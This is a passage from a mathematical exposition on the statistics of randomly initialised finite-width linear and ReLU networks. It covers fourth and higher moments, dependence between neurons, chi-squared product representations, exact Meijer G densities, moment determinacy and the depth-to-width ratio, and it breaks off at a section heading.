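Because the shape changes with depth, no single weight variance keeps both moments constant. At width 100, setting $C_W=1/\sqrt{1.02}\approx0.990$ keeps $G_4$ constant from one hidden layer to the next, but the mean square then falls by about 9 per cent over ten layers.

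### One random variance behind three effects

Subtracting the part that the second moments explain leaves the fourth cumulant, which is the same bracket of index pairings multiplied by

$$G_4^{(\ell)}-\big(G_2^{(\ell)}\big)^2=\Big[\Big(1+\frac2n\Big)^{\ell-1}-1\Big]\big(G_2^{(\ell)}\big)^2\approx\frac{2(\ell-1)}{n}\big(G_2^{(\ell)}\big)^2 .$$

The approximation keeps only the first power of $1/n$. In the example the exact value is 0.195 and the approximation gives 0.18.

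Roberts and Yaida interpret this quantity as a departure from the Gaussian shape, as an interaction between neurons, and as a variation between networks. All three come from $S$, the variance that all the neurons in a layer share once the previous layer is fixed. $S$ equals $C_W$ times the previous layer's mean square, so it varies between networks. Averaging over the newest weights and then over $S$ gives $\mathbb{E}[z_j^4]=3\,\mathbb{E}[S^2]$ for one neuron and $\mathbb{E}[z_j^2z_k^2]=\mathbb{E}[S^2]$ for two. Bahri and colleagues use this to show that the variance of $S$ equals both the covariance between the squares of two neurons and one third of a single neuron's fourth cumulant.

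The factor of three is again the number of pairings. Nica and Ortmann (2026), in *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks*, write the fourth cumulant of any four preactivations as a sum of three terms, one for each pairing. For a single input, each term is the variance of $S$ if its pairing matches each neuron with itself, and zero otherwise. All three terms are therefore nonzero when the four preactivations come from one neuron, but only one is when two come from each of two neurons. *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (2022) rigorously derives the same pattern for networks with nonlinear activation functions, and for the derivatives of their preactivations with respect to the input.

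**Heavy tails of one neuron.** Dividing a neuron's fourth cumulant by its squared variance gives the excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian and here equals

$$3\Big[\Big(1+\frac2n\Big)^{\ell-1}-1\Big] .$$

In the example, the excess kurtosis is 0.585. A neuron in layer 10 lies more than three standard deviations from zero in about 0.6 per cent of draws, compared with 0.3 per cent for a Gaussian. Within a single network, the 100 neurons of layer 10 are a Gaussian sample with variance $S$, so a histogram of their values would have no tendency towards heavy tails. The heavy tails appear only when one pools values from many networks, because $S$ differs from one network to another.

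**Dependence between two neurons.** Two different neurons in a layer are uncorrelated, since $\mathbb{E}[z_jz_k]=0$, but their squares are correlated from layer 2 onwards because both neurons share $S$. With $c=(1+2/n)^{\ell-1}-1$, and in units of $G_2^2$, the covariance of the squares is $c$ and the variance of each square is $2+3c$, so their correlation coefficient is $c/(2+3c)$. This is about 0.075 in the example and stays below one third at any depth.

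Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard (2021), in *Dependence between Bayesian neural network units*, describe the same dependence through probabilities. They prove that neurons in layer 1 are independent. In deeper layers, if each of two neurons is given a positive threshold, both exceed their thresholds at least as often as they would if they were independent, and at most as often if one threshold is positive and the other negative. The shared variance explains this pattern. If one neuron has a value of 3, $S$ is probably large, so the other neuron is more likely to lie above 2 and also more likely to lie below −2.

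The signs of the two neurons are independent. Common measures of whether two variables rise together, such as Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho, are therefore exactly zero, as Vladimirova and colleagues also prove. Someone who checked a layer with these measures alone would wrongly conclude that its neurons were independent.

**Variation between networks.** The third effect concerns the mean square of a whole layer in a single network, $\frac1n\sum_jz_j^2$. Its average over networks is $G_2$. For its variance, one needs the same sum over pairs of neurons as in the recursion:

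$$\mathrm{Var}\Big[\frac1n\sum_jz_j^2\Big]=\frac2n\,G_4^{(\ell)}+\Big[G_4^{(\ell)}-\big(G_2^{(\ell)}\big)^2\Big]=\Big[\Big(1+\frac2n\Big)^{\ell}-1\Big]\big(G_2^{(\ell)}\big)^2 .$$

The exponent is $\ell$, one more than in the other two effects. The bracketed term in the middle is the variance of $S$, which comes from the layers before layer $\ell$. The term $2G_4/n$ arises because the layer has only $n$ neurons, and the mean square of a finite sample varies even when the variance of the neurons is fixed. In layer 1 only this sampling term remains, so the mean square varies between networks even though the neurons are Gaussian and independent.

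In the example, the two parts are 0.024 and 0.195, for a total of 0.219. The standard deviation of the layer's mean square is therefore 47 per cent of its average, compared with 14 per cent for 100 independent Gaussian neurons. Widening layer 10 alone would remove only the smaller part.

The table gives all these quantities for width 100, with the first-order approximation for layer 10 in the last column.

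| Quantity | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 10 | Layer 10, first order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis of one neuron | 0 | 0.06 | 0.585 | 0.54 |
| Covariance of two neurons' squares | 0 | 0.02 | 0.195 | 0.18 |
| Correlation of two neurons' squares | 0 | 0.010 | 0.075 | 0.09 |
| Relative variance of the layer's mean square | 0.02 | 0.040 | 0.219 | 0.20 |

The first-order approximation is about 8 per cent too low for the kurtosis and the covariance. It is too high for the correlation because it leaves out the growth in the variance of each square. The errors increase with depth. At layer 50, the exact covariance is 1.64 and the approximation gives 0.98.

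### Simulations of two neurons

Nica and Ortmann tested these formulas on 65,536 random linear networks of width 32, with $C_W=1$ and an input of mean square 1. They number the first preactivations as layer 0, so their layer $l$ is layer $l+1$ here. With that shift, their expression $(1+2/n)^l-1$ for the covariance of two neurons' squares agrees with the one above. They estimated this covariance at layers up to 33. The two formulas give the following values at four of those layers.

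| Layer | Layer in Nica and Ortmann | Exact covariance | First order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 8 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 17 | 16 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| 33 | 32 | 5.96 | 2.00 |

In both the simulation and the table, the first-order formula is accurate while the depth is small compared with the width, but inaccurate once the two are comparable. By layer 33 it gives only a third of the exact covariance. A purely Gaussian approximation would give zero covariance at every depth.

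A second test looked at the joint distribution of two neurons in layer 5, using about four million pairs. Nica and Ortmann divided the joint probability density by the product of the two separate densities, a ratio that equals 1 everywhere for independent neurons. For neurons with variance 1 and values $x$ and $y$, their approximation to the ratio is

$$1+\frac{\kappa}{4}(x^2-1)(y^2-1),$$

where $\kappa$ is the covariance of the squares, 0.27 in this layer. The formula gives a ratio of about 1.6 when both neurons have values of 2 or −2, whatever their signs, and about 0.8 when one has a value of 2 and the other is at zero. Two large values, or two small ones, thus occur together more often than they would by chance, and a large value with a small one less often.

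The approximation corrects the Gaussian density with a term from the fourth cumulant. Nica and Ortmann prove that, at fixed depth, this reduces the largest error in the probability of any event from order $1/n$ to order $1/n^2$. The approximation is least reliable for extreme values. When they compared densities for one neuron and two inputs, it agreed closely with the simulation near the centre, but in the tails its ratio to the Gaussian density kept growing, while that of the true density did not.

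Day, Kahn and Roberts (2023), in *Feature Learning and Generalization in Deep Networks with Orthogonal Weights*, measured the fourth cumulant in 1,000 networks with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons, a setup that matches the running example. For Gaussian weights, they found excellent agreement with the first-order formula in the early layers. They attribute the deviations in later layers to the terms of order $\ell^2/n^2$ that the formula omits.

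The activation function changes how quickly the dependence between neurons grows with depth. In a ReLU network with one input and the critical weight variance of 2, the factor per layer is $1+5/n$, because setting half the values to zero makes the squares more variable relative to their mean. In the example, the covariance would rise from 0.195 to 0.55. For tanh, Bahri and colleagues give a leading term of $2\ell/(3n)$, about a third of the linear network's.

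### Whether the dependence helps a network learn

Roberts and Yaida call the growth of these effects with depth "actually a good thing". They argue that infinitely wide networks have no dependence between the neurons in a layer and cannot learn useful representations of their inputs, whereas the networks used in practice have this dependence and do learn such representations. This kind of learning, called feature learning, changes how the hidden layers encode the data. If they are right, a little dependence before training is a sign that a network can learn features, although too much makes its outputs unpredictable.

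The two properties do disappear together. With the weight scaling used here, a very wide network trained by gradient descent behaves like a model that is linear in its weights. Its training depends on the neural tangent kernel, a table of how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. At infinite width the kernel stays fixed during training. At finite width, according to Bahri and colleagues, its relative change in one step is proportional to depth divided by width. They call this "weak" feature learning because the change is small compared with the kernel. The fourth cumulant is proportional to the same ratio, to first order.

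The dependence between neurons and the amount of feature learning grow at the same rate, but this does not mean that the dependence causes the learning. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) finds that a standard network can have either a fixed kernel or feature learning in the limit of large width, depending on how the weights and learning rates scale with width. The absence of feature learning in Roberts and Yaida's infinite-width limit is therefore due to the scaling they use, not to width alone.

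The fourth-moment calculation involves a single input, no target and no gradient. In this setting, the neurons depend on each other only through the shared variance $S$. Dividing every preactivation in the layer by $\sqrt S$, using that particular network's value of $S$, would make the neurons exactly independent. They share only a random scale, which contains no information about how one input differs from another. Any connection to features has to come from calculations with several inputs or with gradients.

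The dependence matters more directly in Bayesian learning, which keeps the random networks that agree with the data and discards the rest. Suppose a network has two outputs and the data fix the first. At infinite width the outputs are independent, so the distribution of the second does not change. At finite width it does, but for a single input only its spread changes. Its mean stays at zero because reversing the signs of the weights that feed the second output does not change the first.

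A similar limitation appears with many inputs. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies Bayesian learning when the number of training examples is proportional to the width. In fully connected networks, the leading effect of finite width multiplies the kernel by a single number, so predictions differ from those of an infinitely wide network mostly in their variance. The paper concludes that such networks extract only limited structure from the data.

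Orthogonal weights provide a sharper test of the claim. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. Day and colleagues calculate the moments of linear networks whose square weight matrices are random orthogonal matrices, scaled to have the same weight variance as before. The factor $1+2/n$ then cancels after the first layer, and at every depth

$$G_4^{(\ell)}-\big(G_2^{(\ell)}\big)^2=-\frac{2}{n+2}\big(G_2^{(\ell)}\big)^2 .$$

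For width 100 this is about −0.02, compared with 0.195 at layer 10 for Gaussian weights. The three effects no longer occur together. The layer's mean square is the same in every network, but the squares of two neurons have a slight negative correlation, because one can be large only if others are small. The tails are slightly lighter than a Gaussian's.

Day and colleagues then make the first matrix Gaussian and keep the later ones orthogonal. The fourth cumulant vanishes at every depth and any finite width because the first layer consists of independent Gaussians of equal variance, and rotating them gives another such set. For any number of inputs, the network at the start of training therefore has exactly the same output distribution as a single Gaussian matrix.

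It is still a deep network of finite width, however. A step of gradient descent changes the first matrix by an amount that depends on the later matrices and the error, so the encoding of the inputs in the hidden layers changes too. Feature learning therefore doesn't require dependence between neurons at the start, at least in a linear network. It is less clear how much useful learning survives without that dependence. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) treats it as established that orthogonal weights suppress the harmful growth of fluctuations and preserve the corrections needed for feature learning, but Day and colleagues only speculated that they do, with some experimental support.

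The experiments used nonlinear networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). When depth was small compared with width, Gaussian and orthogonal weights performed essentially the same. When depth was comparable to width, orthogonal weights performed better, and the tangent kernel fluctuated less during training than with Gaussian weights. The larger fluctuations of Gaussian weights therefore brought no visible advantage in these experiments.

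Even when features change, the effect on a linear network's predictions can be smaller than the fourth cumulant suggests. *Lecture notes* (2026), a survey of feature-learning theory, cites a result for deep linear networks that learn from examples produced by another network. In that setting, feature learning changes the error on new data only through corrections of second order or higher, so a first-order calculation would miss the effect.

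## All moments and the exact distribution for one input

The fourth moment measures how much the signal varies between networks but does not give the probability that a neuron takes an extreme value. That probability also depends on the higher moments, which Roberts and Yaida calculate with the same layer-by-layer average. In networks with three or more layers, however, the moments alone do not determine the distribution. A different argument, based on how Gaussian matrices act on vectors, gives the full distribution of a neuron for one input.

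### The fifteen pairings of the sixth moment

A product of six preactivations contains six new weights, which can be paired in fifteen ways, and Wick's theorem sums over these pairings. As with the fourth moment, the neuron indices enter only through a sum of Kronecker deltas, one term for each pairing. Let $G_6^{(\ell)}$ be the coefficient of this sum in layer $\ell$. When all six preactivations come from the same neuron, every term equals 1, so $\mathbb{E}[z^6]=15\,G_6$.

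The sixth moment in the next layer depends on the average cube of this layer's mean square,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac{1}{n_\ell}\sum_{j=1}^{n_\ell}\big(z_j^{(\ell)}\big)^2\Big)^3\Big].$$

Multiplying out the cube gives a sum over three neuron indices $i$, $j$ and $k$, divided by $n_\ell^3$. Each index occurs twice, giving six slots $i,i,j,j,k,k$. A pairing of these slots forces the two indices in each pair to be equal, and its contribution depends on how many indices remain free.

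One pairing matches each slot with the other slot that has the same index. All three indices stay free, so the sum has $n_\ell^3$ equal terms and the contribution is 1.

Six pairings match the two copies of one index and cross the copies of the other two. There are three choices for the matched index and two ways to cross the remaining four slots. Crossing makes the other two indices equal, so two indices remain free and each pairing contributes $1/n_\ell$.

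The other eight pairings separate all the twins. The first $i$ can be paired with either $j$ or either $k$, which gives four choices. If it is paired with a $j$, the second $i$ must be paired with one of the two $k$s, because pairing it with the other $j$ would leave the $k$s paired with each other. The remaining $j$ and $k$ are then paired. All three indices must be equal, so each of these pairings contributes $1/n_\ell^2$.

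The recursion is therefore

$$G_6^{(\ell+1)}=C_W^3\Big(1+\frac{6}{n_\ell}+\frac{8}{n_\ell^2}\Big)G_6^{(\ell)}=C_W^3\Big(1+\frac{2}{n_\ell}\Big)\Big(1+\frac{4}{n_\ell}\Big)G_6^{(\ell)} .$$

With one neuron in the layer the factor is 15, which reproduces the sixth moment of $15\times15=225$ for a product of two Gaussians.

The count also gives the sixth cumulant of a neuron, $15\,(G_6-3G_4G_2+2G_2^3)$. In layer 2 the terms of order $1/n_1$ cancel, leaving only the eight pairings that separate all the twins. The sixth cumulant is then $120/n_1^2$ in units of $G_2^3$, so at width 100 it starts at 0.012, while the fourth starts at 0.06.

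### The factor for every order

For a moment of order $2m$, define $G_{2m}$ in the same way, so that $\mathbb{E}[z^{2m}]=(2m-1)!!\,G_{2m}$. Roberts and Yaida state the general recursion as $G_{2m}^{(\ell+1)}=c_{2m}(n_\ell)\,C_W^m\,G_{2m}^{(\ell)}$ with

$$c_{2m}(n)=\Big(1+\frac2n\Big)\Big(1+\frac4n\Big)\cdots\Big(1+\frac{2m-2}{n}\Big).$$

They check it against the lowest orders and advise against writing out the terms for higher ones. A short counting argument proves it for all $m$. Suppose we have the sum over pairings for $m-1$ indices and add another index with two slots. If the new slots pair with each other, there is one more free index, which gives a factor of $n$. Otherwise they split one of the $m-1$ existing pairs, with each new slot taking one of its members. This can happen in $2(m-1)$ ways, none of which changes the number of free indices, because the new index must equal the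 indices of the pair it joins. Adding the $m$-th index therefore multiplies the sum by $n+2(m-1)$. Dividing by $n$ for each index gives $c_{2m}(n)$.

Applying the recursion from layer 1 onwards gives the full solution

$$G_{2m}^{(\ell)}=\big(G_2^{(\ell)}\big)^m\prod_{\ell'=1}^{\ell-1}c_{2m}(n_{\ell'}) .$$

The table compares the moments of a neuron in layer 10 with those of a Gaussian of the same variance, in the running example of width 100.

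| Order of the moment | Factor per layer | Layer 10, relative to a Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.020 | 1.20 |
| 6 | 1.061 | 1.70 |
| 8 | 1.124 | 2.87 |
| 10 | 1.214 | 5.74 |
| 20 | 2.335 | about 2,060 |

A network whose fourth moment is nearly Gaussian can therefore have a twentieth moment that is far from Gaussian. The weight variance that keeps a moment constant from layer to layer also falls as the order of the moment rises, from 0.990 for the fourth moment to about 0.981 for the sixth and 0.919 for the twentieth.

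### A Gaussian times a product of chi-squared variables

A chi-squared variable with $n$ degrees of freedom is the sum of the squares of $n$ independent standard Gaussian variables. Its moments contain the same factors as $c_{2m}$, and explaining why gives a derivation of $c_{2m}$ that doesn't use pairings.

If the previous layer is fixed at a vector $v$ of $n$ components, the new preactivations are a vector of independent standard Gaussians multiplied by $\sqrt{C_W/n}\,|v|$, where $|v|$ is the length of $v$. Their distribution therefore depends on the length of $v$ but not on its direction. The direction of the new vector is uniformly random, and the squared length of the standard Gaussian vector is a chi-squared variable independent of that direction.

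In a network, let $Q_\ell$ be this chi-squared variable in layer $\ell$, with $n_\ell$ degrees of freedom. The mean square of the layer then follows from that of the previous layer:

$$\frac{1}{n_\ell}\sum_{j=1}^{n_\ell}\big(z_j^{(\ell)}\big)^2=C_W\,\frac{Q_\ell}{n_\ell}\;\frac{1}{n_{\ell-1}}\sum_{j=1}^{n_{\ell-1}}\big(z_j^{(\ell-1)}\big)^2 .$$

The distribution of $Q_\ell$ is the same whatever the previous layer contains, so $Q_\ell$ is independent of all the earlier chi-squared variables. Multiplying the layers together, we get for one neuron in layer $L$

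$$z^{(L)}=\sqrt{G_2^{(L)}}\;g\,\sqrt{\frac{Q_1}{n_1}\,\frac{Q_2}{n_2}\cdots\frac{Q_{L-1}}{n_{L-1}}}\;,$$

where $g$ is a standard Gaussian, independent of every $Q_\ell$. Each neuron in layer $L$ has its own independent $g$, but they all share the square root. The product of chi-squared variables under the root, multiplied by $G_2^{(L)}$, is the random variance $S$ that explained the fourth cumulant, and its entire distribution is now available.

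To check the moments, take the chi-squared density, which is proportional to $q^{n/2-1}e^{-q/2}$, and integrate it against $q^m$:

$$\mathbb{E}[Q^m]=2^m\,\frac{\Gamma(n/2+m)}{\Gamma(n/2)}=n(n+2)(n+4)\cdots(n+2m-2).$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers and satisfies $\Gamma(a+1)=a\,\Gamma(a)$. Dividing by $n^m$ gives $c_{2m}(n)$. Because the chi-squared variables are independent, the moment of their product is the product of their moments, and the Gaussian $g$ contributes the remaining factor $(2m-1)!!$.

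This form also simplifies simulation. With 100 input components, one neuron in layer 10 of the running example depends on 90,100 weights, but its value can be sampled from its exact distribution with nine chi-squared draws and one Gaussian draw. The argument requires Gaussian weights, because with uniform weights the distribution of the output length would depend on the direction of $v$.

The chi-squared form also gives averages that Wick's theorem cannot, such as the mean absolute value of a neuron, which is 0.780 in the example, compared with 0.798 for a Gaussian of the same variance. *Exact marginal prior distributions of finite Bayesian neural networks* (Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2021) gives the average of $|z|^s$ for every real $s\ge0$, where $|z|$ is the length of a whole layer's output or the absolute value of one neuron.

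The ReLU network requires only a small change. Each hidden neuron is active with probability one half, so the chi-squared variable for each layer has a random number of degrees of freedom, equal to the number of active neurons. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan therefore write the ReLU distribution as a mixture of the distributions of narrower linear networks. Averaging over the number of active neurons gives the fourth-moment factor $1+5/n$. If all the neurons in some hidden layer are inactive, the output is exactly zero. This almost never happens at width 100, but with three hidden layers of two neurons each it happens in about 58 per cent of networks. *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) leaves out these zero outputs and writes the rest of the ReLU distribution as a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, as in the linear case.

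### The density in closed form

Averaging the Gaussian density of $g\sqrt S$ over the chi-squared variables gives the probability density of a neuron. Set

$$y=\frac{z^2}{2G_2^{(L)}}\prod_{\ell=1}^{L-1}\frac{n_\ell}{2}.$$

Then the density is

$$p(z)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi G_2^{(L)}}}\left[\prod_{\ell=1}^{L-1}\frac{\sqrt{n_\ell/2}}{\Gamma(n_\ell/2)}\right]G^{L,0}_{0,L}\Big(y\,\Big|\,0,\tfrac{n_1-1}{2},\dots,\tfrac{n_{L-1}-1}{2}\Big).$$

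The last factor is a Meijer G-function, one of a large family of functions that mathematicians define through products of gamma functions. In this case it equals an ordinary integral:

$$G^{L,0}_{0,L}(y\,|\,0,\nu_1,\dots,\nu_{L-1})=\int_0^\infty\!\!\cdots\int_0^\infty \exp\Big(-\frac{y}{t_1\cdots t_{L-1}}\Big)\prod_{\ell=1}^{L-1}t_\ell^{\nu_\ell-1}e^{-t_\ell}\,dt_\ell .$$

Each $t_\ell$ is half of a chi-squared variable. With one layer, there are no integrals, so the function is $e^{-y}$ and $p(z)$ is the Gaussian density. The order of the hidden layers does not matter because the integral is symmetric in them.

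Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan prove the formula by induction on depth and also by direct integration, which produces the chi-squared factors. It agreed perfectly with their simulations of 100 million networks, for depths from 2 to 4 and widths from 1 to 100. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2021), in *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks*, derived the same density independently. They point out that for linear networks it already follows from results on products of Gaussian random matrices. For width one, the density is that of a product of independent Gaussian variables, which *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property* (2021) credits to Springer and Thompson (1970).

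Interest in such densities comes largely from Bayesian learning, where the distribution of random networks serves as the prior, the distribution assumed before seeing any data. The same functions also appear after data are observed. *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (2022) interprets them as densities of products of independent gamma variables (a chi-squared variable is a rescaled gamma variable) and uses this to approximate them for large networks.

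A narrow layer among wide ones strongly affects the density. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan plotted the density for networks with hidden widths 100, $n$ and 100, and judged that a narrow middle layer makes a network more like a uniformly narrow one than a wide one. In the chi-squared form, the two wide layers contribute factors close to 1, so most of the variation comes from the narrow layer. But the tails of the narrow-middle and uniformly narrow networks differ more than the plots suggest. For $n=2$ the excess kurtosis is 3.2, compared with 21 for three layers of two neurons and 0.18 for three layers of 100.

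### Two layers with one or two hidden neurons

For a network with two layers of one neuron each, $C_W=1$ and input 1, we can do the integral by hand. The output is the product of two standard Gaussians. For a fixed value $v$ of one factor, the output is Gaussian with variance $v^2$, so averaging over $v$ gives

$$p(z)=\frac1\pi\int_0^\infty\exp\Big(-\frac{v^2}{2}-\frac{z^2}{2v^2}\Big)\frac{dv}{v}=\frac{1}{\pi}\int_0^\infty e^{-|z|\cosh t}\,dt=\frac{K_0(|z|)}{\pi}.$$

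The second step substitutes $v^2=|z|e^t$ and uses the symmetry between $t$ and $-t$. Near zero, $K_0$, a modified Bessel function of the second kind, grows like $-\log|z|$, so the density is infinite there. For large $|z|$ it decays roughly like $e^{-|z|}$, much more slowly than the Gaussian's $e^{-z^2/2}$.

With two hidden neurons instead of one, the output has the Laplace density, $e^{-\sqrt2|z|}/\sqrt2$, which has a sharp but finite peak. The table compares the three densities, all with variance 1.

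| Value of $z$ | Gaussian | Two hidden neurons | One hidden neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.707 | infinite |
| 0.1 | 0.397 | 0.614 | 0.773 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.172 | 0.134 |
| 3 | 0.0044 | 0.0102 | 0.0111 |
| 5 | 0.0000015 | 0.00060 | 0.0012 |

Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan show that the output of a two-layer linear network with $n_1$ hidden neurons is distributed as a sum of $n_1/2$ independent Laplace variables. With 100 hidden neurons, the sum has 50 terms, so the output is close to Gaussian by the central limit theorem. A Laplace variable has an excess kurtosis of 3, and summing 50 independent ones reduces it to $3/50=0.06$, the value found earlier for layer 2.

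The joint density of a whole layer's outputs can be infinite at the origin even when outputs near the origin are extremely rare. For $k$ neurons, the shape of the joint density depends only on the differences between the hidden widths and $k$. A two-layer network with 100 hidden neurons and 100 outputs therefore has a joint density proportional to $K_0$, now applied to ten times the length of the output vector, and this density is infinite at the origin. Outputs near the origin are still extremely rare because a small ball in 100 dimensions has almost no volume. Each output on its own remains close to Gaussian.

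### How fast the tails fall

For $L$ layers, the probability that $|z|$ exceeds a large value $\rho$ decays roughly like $\exp(-c\,\rho^{2/L})$, where $c$ depends on the widths. A heuristic argument explains the exponent. The output is a product of $L$ independent factors, each with a Gaussian-like tail. The most likely way for the product to reach $\rho$ is for each factor to be about $\rho^{1/L}$, which has probability roughly $\exp(-\text{const}\times\rho^{2/L})$. Vladimirova and colleagues had established the exponent for ReLU-like networks, and Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan derive it from the exact moments for both linear and ReLU networks.

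The exponent does not depend on width, but the distance from zero at which it becomes visible does. A rough estimate from the same argument puts this distance at around $\sqrt n$ standard deviations, or ten at width 100. The tails are noticeably heavier than a Gaussian's much closer to zero than that. In the running example, a neuron in layer 10 lies more than five standard deviations from zero in about 7 of every 100,000 networks, compared with about 6 in ten million for a Gaussian.

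Approximations that start from the Gaussian miss most of this probability. The corrected density of Nica and Ortmann, for example, gives about 9 in a million, roughly an eighth of the exact value. As Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan point out, adding more correction terms does not change the form of the tail, because any finite number of them multiplies the Gaussian density by a polynomial. These approximations are useful for the bulk of the distribution, but rare large outputs require the exact density.

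### Moments that do not fix the distribution

Roberts and Yaida describe their calculation of the higher moments as completing the "goal of determining the full distribution". This assumes that only one distribution has these moments. The moments of a Gaussian determine it uniquely, but when moments grow too quickly with their order, several distributions can share all of them.

Lin (2017), in *Recent Developments on the Moment Problem*, reviews the available tests. Carleman's condition guarantees that the moments determine the distribution if

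$$\sum_{m=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\big[z^{2m}\big]^{-1/(2m)}=\infty .$$

In a linear network, the Gaussian $g$ and each of the $L-1$ chi-squared variables contribute a factor to $\mathbb{E}[z^{2m}]$ that grows roughly like $m^m$. The terms of the sum in Carleman's condition therefore shrink roughly like $m^{-L/2}$. The sum is infinite for one or two layers. With three or more layers it is finite, so the condition fails at any finite width.

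Some distributions violate the condition and are still determined by their moments, so this failure alone does not settle the question. Krein's condition can show that the moments do not determine the distribution. If a positive density $f$ has finite moments of all orders, and the integral of $-\log f(x)/(1+x^2)$ over the whole line is finite, then other distributions have the same moments. In a linear network, $-\log f(x)$ grows like $|x|^{2/L}$, so the integral is finite exactly when $2/L<1$. This holds from three layers upwards, where the earlier condition also fails.

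Lin and Stoyanov (2014), in *On the Moment Determinacy of Products of Non-identically Distributed Random Variables*, prove a theorem that covers these networks, extending earlier work by Stoyanov, Lin and DasGupta on identically distributed factors. The theorem applies to products of independent symmetric variables whose densities are proportional to a power of $|x|$ times $\exp(-\alpha|x|^\beta)$. The moments of such a product determine its distribution if and only if the factors' values of $1/\beta$ add up to at most 1. A Gaussian has $\beta=2$, so the moments determine the distribution of a product of two Gaussians but not of three or more.

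That covers networks of width one. In wider networks, the other factors are square roots of chi-squared variables, which are never negative but also have densities with $\beta=2$. A second theorem in the same paper covers products that mix symmetric and non-negative variables. It shows that the moments do not determine the distribution of a Gaussian times two or more such factors. So for every linear network with at least three layers and finite widths, infinitely many other distributions have the same moments as a neuron in the last layer.

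Lin's survey includes an explicit example, due to Berg, for the cube of a Gaussian variable $w$. In network terms, this is the output of three layers of one neuron that all use the same weight, with input 1. If $w$ has variance 1/2, its cube has the density

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{3\sqrt\pi}\,|x|^{-2/3}\exp\big(-|x|^{2/3}\big).$$

Now multiply $f$ by

$$1+\tfrac12\Big[\cos\big(\sqrt3\,|x|^{2/3}\big)-\sqrt3\,\sin\big(\sqrt3\,|x|^{2/3}\big)\Big].$$

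This factor oscillates between 0 and 2, so the product is never negative. The oscillating part integrates to zero against every power $x^k$ with $k=0,1,2,\dots$, so the new function is also a probability density and has the same moments as $f$. The two distributions still differ considerably, and the mean absolute value is 25 per cent lower for the new density.

### How the chi-squared form closes the gap

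The derivation of the chi-squared form does not use moments, so it does not matter that other distributions have the same moments. It starts from the known distribution of the weights and tracks the length of the signal through the layers, which gives the distribution of the output directly. The moments then follow from that distribution.

The averages of $|z|^{it}$, where $i$ is the imaginary unit and $t$ is any real number, supply the information that the integer moments lack. Since $|z|^{it}=e^{it\log|z|}$, these averages give the characteristic function of $\log|z|$, which is a sum of independent terms, one from the Gaussian and one from each chi-squared variable. A characteristic function always determines its distribution, however heavy the tails. Because $z$ and $-z$ are equally likely, the distribution of $\log|z|$ in turn determines that of $z$.

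These averages are moments of imaginary order, and the gamma-function formula for chi-squared moments also holds for them. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan use moments of complex order to identify their integral with the Meijer G-function by Mellin inversion. The two densities in Berg's example have equal moments at every even order but not in between. For example, their mean absolute values differ.

In a wide network, the moments that cause the problem have very high order. At width 100, the factors $1+2k/n$ in $c_{2m}$ reach 2 only at $k=50$, which first appears in the moment of order 102. Someone who uses the fourth or sixth moment to describe the bulk of the distribution is therefore unlikely to notice the problem.

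It also does not affect the limit of infinite width at fixed depth, where every moment approaches its Gaussian value. A theorem of Fréchet and Shohat, which Lin also reviews, states that distributions converge if their moments converge to those of a distribution uniquely determined by its moments, as the Gaussian is. The theorem no longer establishes convergence when depth and width grow together in a fixed ratio. For ReLU networks in that limit, Noci and colleagues found that the output has the moments of a Gaussian multiplied by a log-normal variable (one whose logarithm is Gaussian), but could not conclude from the moments alone that the output distribution converges to that product.

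## The depth-to-width ratio

When a network is both deep and wide, its moments do not determine which distribution a neuron approaches. The chi-squared form does, because it writes the mean square of a layer as a product of independent random factors. At $C_W=1$, taking the logarithm gives a sum with one term per layer:

$$\ln\frac{\text{mean square of layer }L}{\text{mean square of the input}}=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\ln\frac{Q_\ell}{n_\ell}.$$

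In a layer of 100 neurons, $Q_\ell/n_\ell$ has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.14. For a wide layer of $n$ neurons, the logarithm of this factor has a mean of about $-1/n$ and a variance of about $2/n$. The mean is negative because decreasing the factor slightly from 1 changes its logarithm more than increasing it by the same amount. For example, $\ln 0.9=-0.105$ but $\ln 1.1=0.095$.

The terms are independent, so their variances add. After $L$ layers of width $n$, the logarithm has a mean of about $-L/n$ and a variance of about $2L/n$. Depth and width therefore enter only through the depth-to-width ratio

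$$r=\frac Ln .$$

Bahri and colleagues use this argument to explain why the ratio appears. The logarithm of the length has mean $-1/(2n)$ and variance $1/(2n)$ per layer, but they give half these values.

If the widths differ, $r$ is the sum of $1/n_\ell$ over the hidden layers. With equal widths this sum is $(L-1)/n$, which differs noticeably from $L/n$ only in shallow networks. The exact formulas for one neuron use this sum, while those for the mean square of a whole layer also include that layer's own term, $1/n_L$. In the running example, layer 10 at width 100, $r$ is 0.09 for one neuron and 0.10 for the layer.

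Networks of very different sizes behave alike if they have the same $r$. Five hidden layers of 10 neurons and 500 hidden layers of 1,000 neurons both give $r=0.5$, and the fourth moment of an output neuron is 2.49 times the Gaussian value in the first network and 2.72 times in the second. Changing only the depth or only the width of the second network has a much larger effect. Reducing the depth to 50 hidden layers lowers the fourth moment to 1.11 times the Gaussian value, and reducing the width to 100 neurons raises it to about 20,000 times. *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* calls $L/n$ the "effective network depth".

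### Two limits that do not commute

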